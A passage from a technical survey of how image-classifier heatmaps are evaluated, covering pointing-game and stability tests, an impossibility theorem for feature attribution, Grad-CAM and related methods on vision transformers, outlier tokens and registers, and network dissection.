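SaCo accounts for how much brighter one region of a heatmap is than another, whereas a deletion curve uses only the order of brightness. SaCo also removes pixels, so the objection about unnatural images applies to it too.

### Checking the location

Location tests leave the image intact and compare the heatmap with a box or outline around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the object, and a method's score is its share of hits across a dataset. The energy-based form uses the whole map and calculates the fraction of its total value inside the box $B$:

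$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}\Phi_i}{\sum_i \Phi_i},$$

with negative values set to zero.

Even an uninformative heatmap scores above zero on both measures. If the box covers 40% of the image, a peak placed at random lands inside it 40% of the time, and a uniform heatmap has an $E$ of 0.4. A score of 0.6 is then only a modest improvement over a uniform heatmap, but it would be impressive if the boxes covered 5% of each image. Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle. On datasets of large, centred objects, Nishankar and colleagues found in the HiLRP study that a fixed Gaussian blob, which never uses the image, came close to the maximum pointing-game score. It also beat most real methods in average precision, another location measure. Comparing $E$ with the box's share of the image corrects for size, but a fair test also needs to compare the method with a central blob. Tighter outlines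 of the object help too, since boxes include background.

Even with these corrections, a location score tests the network and the heatmap together, so a heatmap that correctly marks the grass still scores badly. A method that highlights prominent objects whatever the network does may score well. In the HiLRP study, researchers applied an earlier form of LRP to five hierarchical networks, and the relevance passed backwards either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its proper size. The resulting maps no longer divided up the prediction, but they still located objects well, because even a map that sums to zero has a highest point.

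### Images with known answers

Researchers can know what a heatmap should highlight if they control both the images and the task. In the espresso experiment, a simple example, only one of the two pictures determined the label, so an accurate network had to use it. In FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset by Robin Hesse and colleagues, a graphics program assembles artificial birds from separate parts. Researchers can delete a beak or a wing and render the scene again without leaving a grey hole. The drop in the class score shows how much the network relied on that part, and the heatmap should give the part corresponding importance.

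The key covers only whole parts, so it can show that the beak mattered, but not whether its colour or its tip did. It also has the same problem as the example with the two dogs. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the bird, deleting only one of them changes nothing.

There is some evidence that the results may not carry over to photographs. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce ground-truth heatmaps with images generated by fixed rules. This required very simple networks, and the results did not predict what they later found with more complex networks and data. A rendered bird has a few distinct parts, whereas in a photograph the lighting, background and object often vary together. Known-answer tests are therefore better for rejecting a method that fails an easy case than for certifying one that passes.

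### Stability

Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in a heatmap when the image changes slightly:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\big\|.$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has a maximum size $r$, usually too small for a person to notice. In practice, software samples random perturbations and keeps the largest change in the explanation it finds, so it may miss the true maximum. Lower values are better, on the reasoning that two images a person can't tell apart should have the same explanation.

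That reasoning holds only if the network treats the images alike. If an imperceptible change makes the network use different evidence, a faithful heatmap must change too. The fixed Gaussian blob has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, so the measure is informative only for heatmaps that have passed some other test.

### How far the tests agree

Researchers disagree on what some of the tests measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classes weight randomisation as a test of fidelity, while *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) puts it in a category separate from faithfulness.

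Tomsett and colleagues evaluated measures of heatmap fidelity using methods for checking psychological tests. For each image, they ranked the attribution methods by their scores on a measure, then used Krippendorff's alpha to assess how well the rankings agreed across images. Alpha is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance. They also correlated the scores that different measures gave to the same heatmaps. With four attribution methods and an edge detector, they found that the measures could be statistically unreliable and did not capture the same notion of fidelity. They tested one small CNN on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

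Disagreement has persisted on larger and newer networks. In a 2026 benchmark of thirteen methods, for example, Nishankar and colleagues found that one method gave consistently stable heatmaps that located objects poorly. In response, the HiLRP study replaced faithfulness correlation with other criteria. One is agreement with Shapley values, which measure how much the score changes when a region is added, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added. Another is conservation, meaning that the heatmap's values add up to the score. HiLRP does best on these criteria, but an independent comparison would be more persuasive because HiLRP's designers chose the criteria and built the method to satisfy conservation.

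### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some common questions about a model, a heatmap whose values add up to the model's score is not guaranteed to be informative.

Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the network would respond if one feature, such as a pixel, changed by up to $\delta$. The user has to choose between two answers, such as that the score rises or that it falls, using only the attribution. The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives attributions that sum to the difference between the score for the image and the average score for a baseline. With a linear method, if the score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP,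 which assigns Shapley values to features, have both properties.

Two further conditions must hold. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user cares about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

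The user's success then has a limit:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability of choosing the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second answer when it is true. Each is calculated for the network where it is lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

A one-pixel image shows the problem. Suppose the pixel's value $t$ is 0.8 and the baseline is black, or 0. Since the pixel is the only feature, by completeness its attribution must equal $f(0.8)-f(0)$.

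| Network | Score for $t$ up to 0.4 | Score for $t$ above 0.4 | Attribution at 0.8 | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $t$ | $t$ | 0.8 | Score rises |
| B | $3t$ | $1.6-t$ | 0.8 | Score falls |
| C | $2t$ | $0.8$ | 0.8 | No change |

The attribution is the same for all three networks because it depends on the whole path from black, while the user is asking what happens near 0.8. The plain gradients at that point are 1, −1 and 0, which is the correct answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the correct answer in general for sufficiently small changes.

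The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. Grad-CAM generally isn't complete either. CAM's heatmap values do add up to the score, but CAM explains the part of the network after the last feature maps, which is linear and so doesn't meet the richness condition. Falling outside the theorem does not make these methods reliable for larger changes in the pixels.

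The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten CNNs on each of three sets of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. The theorem does not explain the failures of the last three methods. People also rarely use a heatmap to ask about one pixel, but the theorem extends to groups of pixels, so it still applies when someone uses a complete and linear method to study regions.

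*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rank them differently, and no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper's examples are decision trees and linear models, but neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a user who has defined a precise question can answer it by running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the features do, and the question is whether altering them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect for a single feature with a probability of about 92%. For ten pixels that vary independently, they estimate that reaching a probability over 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this number grows exponentially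 with the number of pixels. Darkening a whole region by one adjustable amount involves only a single feature, so testing its effect still takes few trials.

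## Heatmaps on vision transformers

Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by their average gradients and adds up the results. In a CNN, the convolutional layers supply those maps. A ViT has token vectors and attention weights instead, so applying Grad-CAM to it requires choosing what to use as a feature map. Different choices give different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### What "Grad-CAM on a ViT" leaves undecided

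Wall and colleagues list six sets of values in every transformer block that Grad-CAM could use: the token vectors after the normalisation step that precedes attention, the attention weights, the output of each attention head, the tokens after the second normalisation, the output of the MLP, and the output of the whole block. All but the attention weights contain a vector for each token, and Grad-CAM can treat the entries of that vector as channels. Attention weights contain one number for each pair of tokens. Software usually keeps the numbers that link the class token to each patch and treats each head as a channel. A heatmap made from token vectors shows which patch features contribute to the score, whereas one made from attention weights shows which patches the class token drew information from.

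The next decision is which gradients to use. Averaging over the patch tokens is closest to the original method, but it can produce a blank map in the last block. Many ViTs compute the class score from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam avoids this by taking the normalised tokens at the start of the block, which still affect the class token through attention. Another option is to use only the gradient at the class token, which assumes that a given vector entry means the same thing in the class token as in a patch token.

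The scores then have to form a grid. For a plain ViT, software drops the class token and arranges the remaining 196 scores in the order the network cut the patches. Some models have other tokens without a location, and the software must drop those too. In a model where words attend to image patches, the output of the attention step has one vector per word, so it cannot form an image grid.

With several attention heads, the heatmap also depends on whether negative values are set to zero before or after the heads are added. Suppose two heads contribute 2 and −1.5 at one patch, and 0.6 each at another. Adding the heads first gives 0.5 and 1.2, so the second patch is brighter. Setting negative values to zero first gives 2 and 1.2, so the first patch is brighter.

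ViT-Base has twelve blocks, so six candidate tensors per block and two ways of using gradients give 144 possible maps before any choice about heads. Wall and colleagues computed maps of this kind for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and others looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. A researcher could therefore pick a convincing map from many candidates, though one photograph is not enough to determine which is most faithful.

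### An audit of 175 papers

To find out how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They limited the search to publicly available papers from major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of about 550 candidates, 175 had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT or a similar model.

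| How the paper supports its use of Grad-CAM | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only Grad-CAM work designed for CNNs | 101 (58%) |
| Justifies the adaptation, or states which ViT version it follows | 26 (15%) |
| Cites a ViT version without stating that it used it | 18 (10%) |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 (10%) |
| Cites no earlier Grad-CAM work | 13 (7%) |

These counts cover citation and justification, so they do not show how many papers omit the layer or the tensor. A paper that cites only the original method could still describe its own version, and published code might supply details missing from the text. The closer reading of 13 distinct adaptations gives more direct evidence. Although these were the best-documented cases, five did not identify the exact tensor, and five left some of the aggregation unclear, such as whether they averaged heads before or after applying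 gradients. Three did not clearly explain how they treated tokens without a location, and two did not clearly explain which score they differentiated.

Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them inside a larger method, for example to propose a region for segmentation, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. In the latter 40 papers, an unstated choice can change the results as well as the heatmaps.

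### A benchmark on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues released a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks. They used a fixed set of 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet photographs, and made heatmaps for the class each network predicted. They took the absolute value of every heatmap and rescaled it from 0 to 1. Rescaling puts the methods on a common scale, but taking the absolute value makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it.

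The networks differ mainly in how they exchange information between parts of the image. Swin restricts attention to small windows, which shift between layers. PVT-v2 shrinks the grid that tokens attend to. MaxViT alternates between attention within blocks and attention across a sparse grid, and MobileViT combines convolution with attention. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less computation because it does not calculate a separate weight for each pair of tokens.

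The table gives pointing-game scores for the object's box and energy-based scores for its exact outline. VarGrad, included for comparison, measures how much a pixel's gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM++, peak in box | Grad-CAM, energy in outline | VarGrad, energy in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 97% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
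| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 49% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 84% | 88% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 100% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 100% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 70% | 44% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55% | 56% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random point or map | 61% | 61% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, which is why a random point does so well. Grad-CAM's near-perfect scores show little more than that its peak stayed near the middle. On Swin-B, for example, the peak is in the box every time, but about half the heatmap lies outside the object. VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by the outline measure. Nishankar and colleagues computed this measure for only six gradient and CAM methods, and none scored above 0.60.

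Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures. Its pointing score of 55% is below chance if the sample was 1,000 images. The sample size is somewhat uncertain because Nishankar and colleagues report most of the same scores in the HiLRP paper but give a sample of 100. With 100 images, the standard error would be five percentage points, too large to distinguish 55% from the chance level of 61%. The fall from 98% on ResNet-50 would be clear with either sample size.

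The average correlation between methods' rankings on different networks was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A method's rank on CNNs is therefore a weak guide to its rank on transformers.

The next table gives pointing scores on three of the networks, along with max-sensitivity and average running times. Lower max-sensitivity means more stable heatmaps. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. Attention rollout and AttnLRP were designed for transformers, and Nishankar and colleagues ran them only on ViT-B/16.

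| Method | ResNet-50, peak in box | ViT-B/16, peak in box | EfficientViT-B2, peak in box | ViT-B/16, max-sensitivity | Time per heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82% | 65% | 66% | 2.69 | 32 ms |
| Input×Gradient | 86% | 64% | 64% | 3.29 | 22 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 92% | 64% | 90% | 1.11 | 480 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 97% | 85% | 92% | 0.70 | 21 ms |
| VarGrad | 98% | 76% | 92% | 16.41 | 40 ms |
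| GradientSHAP | 92% | 70% | 84% | 1.42 | 33 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% | 1.94 | 27 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97% | 49% | 56% | 17.18 | 24 ms |
| Attention rollout | – | 64% | – | 0.09 | 41 ms |
| AttnLRP | – | 83% | – | 0.93 | 57 ms |
| Occlusion | 95% | 76% | 88% | 1.00 | 11.0 s |
| RISE | 82% | 73% | 78% | 0.19 | 670 ms |
| LIME | 94% | 87% | 90% | 1.68 | 1.5 s |

Occlusion took about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad and did not locate objects better on any of these three networks. Small differences in running time are less informative. For example, SmoothGrad ran faster than a single plain gradient here, which should not happen because SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

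Nishankar and colleagues also ranked eleven methods on each of eight networks. In Friedman tests, the ranks for localisation and stability differed more than chance would explain, but with so few networks the follow-up comparisons could separate only methods that were far apart in rank. SmoothGrad located objects better than plain gradients and Input×Gradient, and RISE was more stable than GradientSHAP and LIME. Grad-CAM led on particular networks but had no significant overall advantage.

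Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish the methods (p = 0.57). The average score for each combination of method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by about 0.23. The robustness of modern ViTs to masking cannot fully explain this, because the correlations were just as close to zero on ResNet-50. The test settings may matter more. Each trial altered only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image's pixels, and each image had 20 trials instead of the software's usual 100.

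A second faithfulness measure, which removes pixels step by step, was inconclusive (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests). Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about where heatmaps fall and how stable they are, but very little about whether they are faithful.

The networks have between 9 and 88 million parameters and differ in both size and architecture, so the study's main limitation is that it cannot isolate the effect of size. The study is a preprint based on a single random seed. It covers eight image classifiers and leaves self-supervised models such as DINOv2 to later work.

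### Why CAM methods fail on some transformers

Ordinary attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens. Linear attention replaces the exponential in that calculation with a simpler function $\phi$ of each query and key, so the output for token $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)}.$$

The two sums are the same for every token, so the network computes them once, and total computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Nishankar and colleagues propose that this sharing spreads information so evenly that the cells of the last grid become similar. Across 20 images, they found that feature strength varied between cells by 0.29 of the mean in EfficientViT and 0.56 in Swin. When the cells are this similar, small differences unrelated to the object can determine where the heatmap peaks.

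This is plausible but not yet established. Every patch in ViT-B/16 can also attend to every other patch, yet Grad-CAM's peak still falls in the box 93% of the time, so global attention alone does not cause the failure. The HiLRP paper instead attributes the failure to the lack of a final spatial feature map, but a check in the benchmark found that EfficientViT has a 7 by 7 grid like Swin's. VarGrad's high score of 0.57 on EfficientViT-B2 shows that the network's gradients do respond to the object, so the failure seems to come from Grad-CAM rather than from the network ignoring the object.

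Grad-CAM++ fails for a different reason. The coefficient it applies to each gradient $g$ is $1/(2+g\sum A)$, where $\sum A$ is the channel's total activation, and it becomes enormous when $g\sum A$ is close to −2. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes this more likely because contributions from many locations can cancel. In a separate run on 100 images, the median max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 2.03, but it was 523 for one image. On MaxViT-S, the method failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin-B, it was as stable as Grad-CAM.

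The signs of the activations may also matter. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 cannot be negative, so the denominator can reach zero only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. Normalised ViT tokens have negative entries, so the denominator can also reach zero where the gradient is positive, and Grad-CAM++ keeps positive gradients. Measuring the denominator would help to separate these explanations, but Nishankar and colleagues did not do this.

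The same rerun shows how much the implementation matters. Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main benchmark but 0.27 with the researchers' own minimal code. They attributed the difference to the software and the choice of layer. The audit found that many papers do not justify details like these.

### Outlier tokens in larger models

Another problem became well known in networks larger than any in the benchmark. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Timothée Darcet and colleagues examined patch tokens in DINOv2, a family of self-supervised ViTs. About 2% of the tokens in its largest model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared in the middle layers, usually at patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background. Within DINOv2, they appeared only in the Large, Huge and giant models, which have about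 300 million parameters or more. The size threshold depends on training, since CLIP models can have outliers at Base size.

Simple models trained on single outlier tokens were worse at predicting the patch's position or reconstructing its pixels than those trained on normal patch tokens, but better at identifying the class of the whole image. The network seems to reuse patches with little information of their own to store information about the entire image.

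In a vision transformer, the token for an image patch may store information that doesn't describe that patch. An attention map may then show bright spots on an empty patch of sky because the class token uses the information stored there. The map accurately shows which token the network used, but a viewer may wrongly conclude that the sky was important.

Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training. Registers do not correspond to any patch, and the network discards them at the end. Adding them removed the outliers and made the attention maps much smoother. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation, but the network has to be trained with them. The cleaner maps may not be more complete explanations, because part of the evidence may now pass through the registers, which have no place on the image grid and so do not appear in the heatmap.

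Two methods from 2025 avoid training a network from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Nick Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers to a small set of MLP units. Their method moves the high activations of those units to an extra, untrained token when the network runs. They report results comparable to those of trained registers. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* adds registers to an existing network and trains only a small part of its weights, without labels. The network learns to reproduce cleaner features, made by averaging its original outputs over shifted and flipped copies of each image.

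### Methods made for transformers

#### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows attention from block to block. If $A_L$ is the attention matrix of block $L$, averaged over heads, the method computes

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that passes through the block unchanged. Suppose the class token's attention weight on patch 1 is 0.4 in the second block, and patch 1's weight on patch 2 is 0.6 in the first. Both weights are halved, so this route adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the score of patch 2. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final matrix.

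Rollout never uses the class score, so it gives the same map for "dog" and "cat". Multiplying many averaged attention matrices also tends to even out the values. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found that the maps were nearly flat. Their peak fell in the box 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point would, yet they had the best stability score for that network. Rollout needs a class token and explicit attention weights between all tokens, so it was undefined on the other six transformers in the benchmark.

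#### AttnLRP and HiLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If an output of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 has a relevance of 5, the first input gets 3 and the second gets 2. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for attention. Where attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, each gets half the relevance. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation around the current values. Its published rules cover ordinary attention. In the benchmark, the peak of its heatmap on ViT-B/16 fell inside the box 83% of the time.

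Networks such as Swin and PVT-v2 also merge patches, shift windows and shrink grids, for which AttnLRP has no rules. HiLRP covers these steps by sorting a network's operations into four types:

- Linear maps divide relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, with extra weight on positive contributions.
- For products of two image-dependent quantities, HiLRP treats one as fixed and sends all the relevance through the other.
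- Normalisation steps and gates count as fixed scaling.
- Steps that only rearrange values pass relevance along unchanged.

A new architecture then needs new rules only if it contains an operation outside these types. HiLRP holds attention weights fixed and propagates relevance only through the values. In an ablation, this kept 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. Because the weights are fixed, the heatmap cannot show why the network attended where it did. A region that directs attention elsewhere but contributes little itself gets almost no relevance.

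Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP had pointing scores of 96% to 98% on Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT and both EfficientViTs. On ViT-B/16, it scored only 70%, against 93% for Grad-CAM. HiLRP also does not fully cover MobileViT-v2, which normalises over the whole image at once. The researchers compared HiLRP's heatmaps with Shapley values on 50 images. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.417, against 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T and PVT-v2, the differences between HiLRP and Grad-CAM were within the margin of error.

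HiLRP is less exact in practice than in theory. Its maps add up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score, because its rule for convolutions and patch embeddings loses relevance before it reaches the pixels. HiLRP avoids the zero or inflated totals that AttnLRP gives on these networks, but it leaves part of the prediction unassigned. The evidence comes from one group, since everyone who wrote the HiLRP paper also worked on the benchmark.

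#### Activation patching

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, measured a patch's importance by copying its activations from the network's run on a photograph into a run on a blank image. The method copies the activations for the patch and its immediate neighbours, usually a 3 by 3 square, through the first two-thirds of the layers. The resulting class score becomes the heatmap value for the central patch, and the method repeats this for every patch.

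Copying activations preserves the information that patch tokens contain from the rest of the photograph, whereas inserting nine patches of pixels into a blank image would lose it. Izadi and colleagues stop at two-thirds because attention between patches of the same object peaks in the middle layers, and after that the tokens contain more information from the background. A direct implementation needs one run per patch. They reduce this to two runs, one on the photograph and one that processes all the patches together, with a separate class token for each patch.

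The study tested the method on ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT3 models, mostly with 500 ImageNet images. On ViT-L/16, its heatmap's peak fell inside the object's outline 73% of the time, compared with 50% for Grad-CAM. On DINOv2-L, both scored close to 40%, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead. Grad-CAM scored 45% on ViT-B/16 in this study, less than half its score in the benchmark, partly because outlines are much stricter than boxes. Differences in implementation may also contribute.

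Izadi and colleagues also provide some of the evidence on size that the benchmark lacks, because they tested several sizes of each model family. They subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so higher values are better. For DINOv2 the results, in percentage points, were:

| DINOv2 model | Attention rollout | Grad-CAM | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
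| Small | 24.0 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| Base | 19.1 | 32.5 | 41.4 |
| Large | 10.9 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| Giant (1.1 billion parameters) | 7.2 | 21.7 | 37.6 |

Larger models can recognise an object with more of the image missing, which lowers this measure for any heatmap. But between the smallest and largest DINOv2 models, activation patching lost only three points, while Grad-CAM lost almost sixteen. This suggests that Grad-CAM itself gets worse on larger DINOv2 models. Outlier tokens may contribute at the two largest sizes, though the decline starts between Small and Base. Grad-CAM also fell further behind activation patching between the Base and Huge versions of DeiT3, from 2.6 to 6.4 points. CLIP and the supervised ViTs showed no steady trend, so the effect seems to depend on training as well as size.

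Activation patching itself needs independent tests. Izadi and colleagues chose the two-thirds cutoff after comparing insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet, the same measures and dataset they used for the main results. The method creates internal states that no real image would produce, and it performed worse on CNNs, possibly because they are less robust to unfamiliar inputs. It also tests one small neighbourhood at a time, so it can miss evidence that depends on a combination of distant parts, such as a head at one end of the image and a tail at the other.

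## Network dissection: matching units to labelled concepts

Network dissection gives each unit in a network a label, such as "lamp" or "grass". The labels help address what the network recognised in the bright region of a heatmap, which even a faithful heatmap does not show. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats every convolutional unit as a rough segmentation tool. It forms a mask from the pixels where a unit is most active, then searches a collection of annotated images for the concept whose outline best matches that mask.

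### From activations to a label

Bau and colleagues built the collection, called Broden, by merging five datasets of annotated photographs. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories. (The rows below add up to more, presumably because some words belong to several categories.)

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the annotation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
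| Object | 584 | 491 | Outline |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Outline |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outline |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Every pixel, assigned by software |

One pixel can have several labels. A pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's feature map. For unit $k$, it finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every location in every image. It then enlarges the feature map to the size of the annotations by interpolation and keeps the pixels at or above $T_k$, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the annotated mask of concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together:

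$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums include only images that have at least one label in the same category as $c$. Otherwise a photograph labelled only for materials would count as containing no dog, even if it showed one. The unit takes the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that its detectors cover, so ten units with the label "dog" add one to the total.

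Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels across the dataset, the "dog" mask covers 2,000, and they share 300. The union is 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,200, or about 0.14. That is well above the cut-off, even though 40% of the unit's mask lies outside the "dog" mask and the unit's mask covers only 15% of the "dog" mask.

A cut-off of 0.04 is still far above chance, since a mask of the same size placed at random would have an IoU of at most about 0.005 with any one concept. But the method picks the best of 1,197 concepts, which makes a high score by chance more likely, especially for concepts with few images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that the error in a measured IoU depends on the number of examples in the union of unit and concept, not on the size of the whole dataset.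 By their formula, it takes about 3,400 independent examples in each union to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all 1,197 scores are within 0.04 of their true values. Typical errors should be smaller than this worst-case bound, but Broden has only 38 images for the average scene.

### A ceiling on the score

The fixed threshold limits how high the IoU can go. If a unit's mask covers a share $u$ of the pixels and the concept covers a share $c$, the best possible match has the smaller mask entirely inside the larger one:

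$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(u,c)}{\max(u,c)}.$$

With $u$ fixed at 0.5%, a concept that covers 10% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.05, even if every active pixel falls on it. A concept that covers more than 12.5% cannot pass the cut-off. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colours, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and has a maximum IoU of 0.055. For an object that covers 1%, the maximum is 0.5. An IoU of 0.05 is therefore close to the maximum for a common colour but only a tenth of the maximum for an object of that size.

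This calculation assumes the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the scored images. A unit that responds mainly to the texture photographs could be active on 2% of their pixels, and the ceiling for a concept that covers 10% of those pixels would then be 0.2.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This result supports comparisons between whole networks more than comparisons between labels. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that lowering the activation threshold favours some categories of label over others, which is consistent with a ceiling that depends on a concept's size.

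### Comparison with human labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels that network dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Raters saw 15 images with the regions that most activated a unit highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the study, reports that some phrases came from people and others from network dissection, and that raters did not know which.

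| Layer | Units that people could interpret | Human labels accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The acceptance rates cover only the units that people could interpret. At conv5, raters accepted the method's labels for 71% of the 194 interpretable units, or about 138, which is 54% of the layer. The method did worst at conv1, where Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of units. Textures were difficult even at conv5, where raters accepted 39% of the texture labels from dissection and 96% of those from people, although only 23 units were involved. Some disagreements were about how to describe the same pattern. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had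 written "horizontal lines".

The raters saw only the regions that activated each unit most. Their votes show whether a label is plausible for those regions, but not how the unit behaves at lower activations.

### The rotation test

A layer with 256 units represents each image location as a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. Earlier research had suggested that the axes were no more meaningful than random directions. If so, labelling individual units would be arbitrary.

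Bau and colleagues tested whether concept detectors depend on the choice of axes by rotating the representation. They multiplied AlexNet's conv5 activations $f(x)$ by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all 256 original ones. The rotation loses no information, since a network that receives $r = Qf(x)$ and computes $g(Q^\top r)$ gives exactly the same output as the original network $g(f(x))$. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique concept detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the axes turned further.

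The extended study repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. When it also retrained the layers above the rotated representation, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation, so the network could learn from the mixed units almost as well as from the unrotated ones.

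The test shows that the axes of these networks match Broden's concepts much better than random directions do. It also shows that a network can keep its accuracy while losing most of its interpretable units, so accuracy alone does not indicate how many it has. The test does not show that each unit has a single meaning, or that the network uses a unit for the concept the unit is labelled with.

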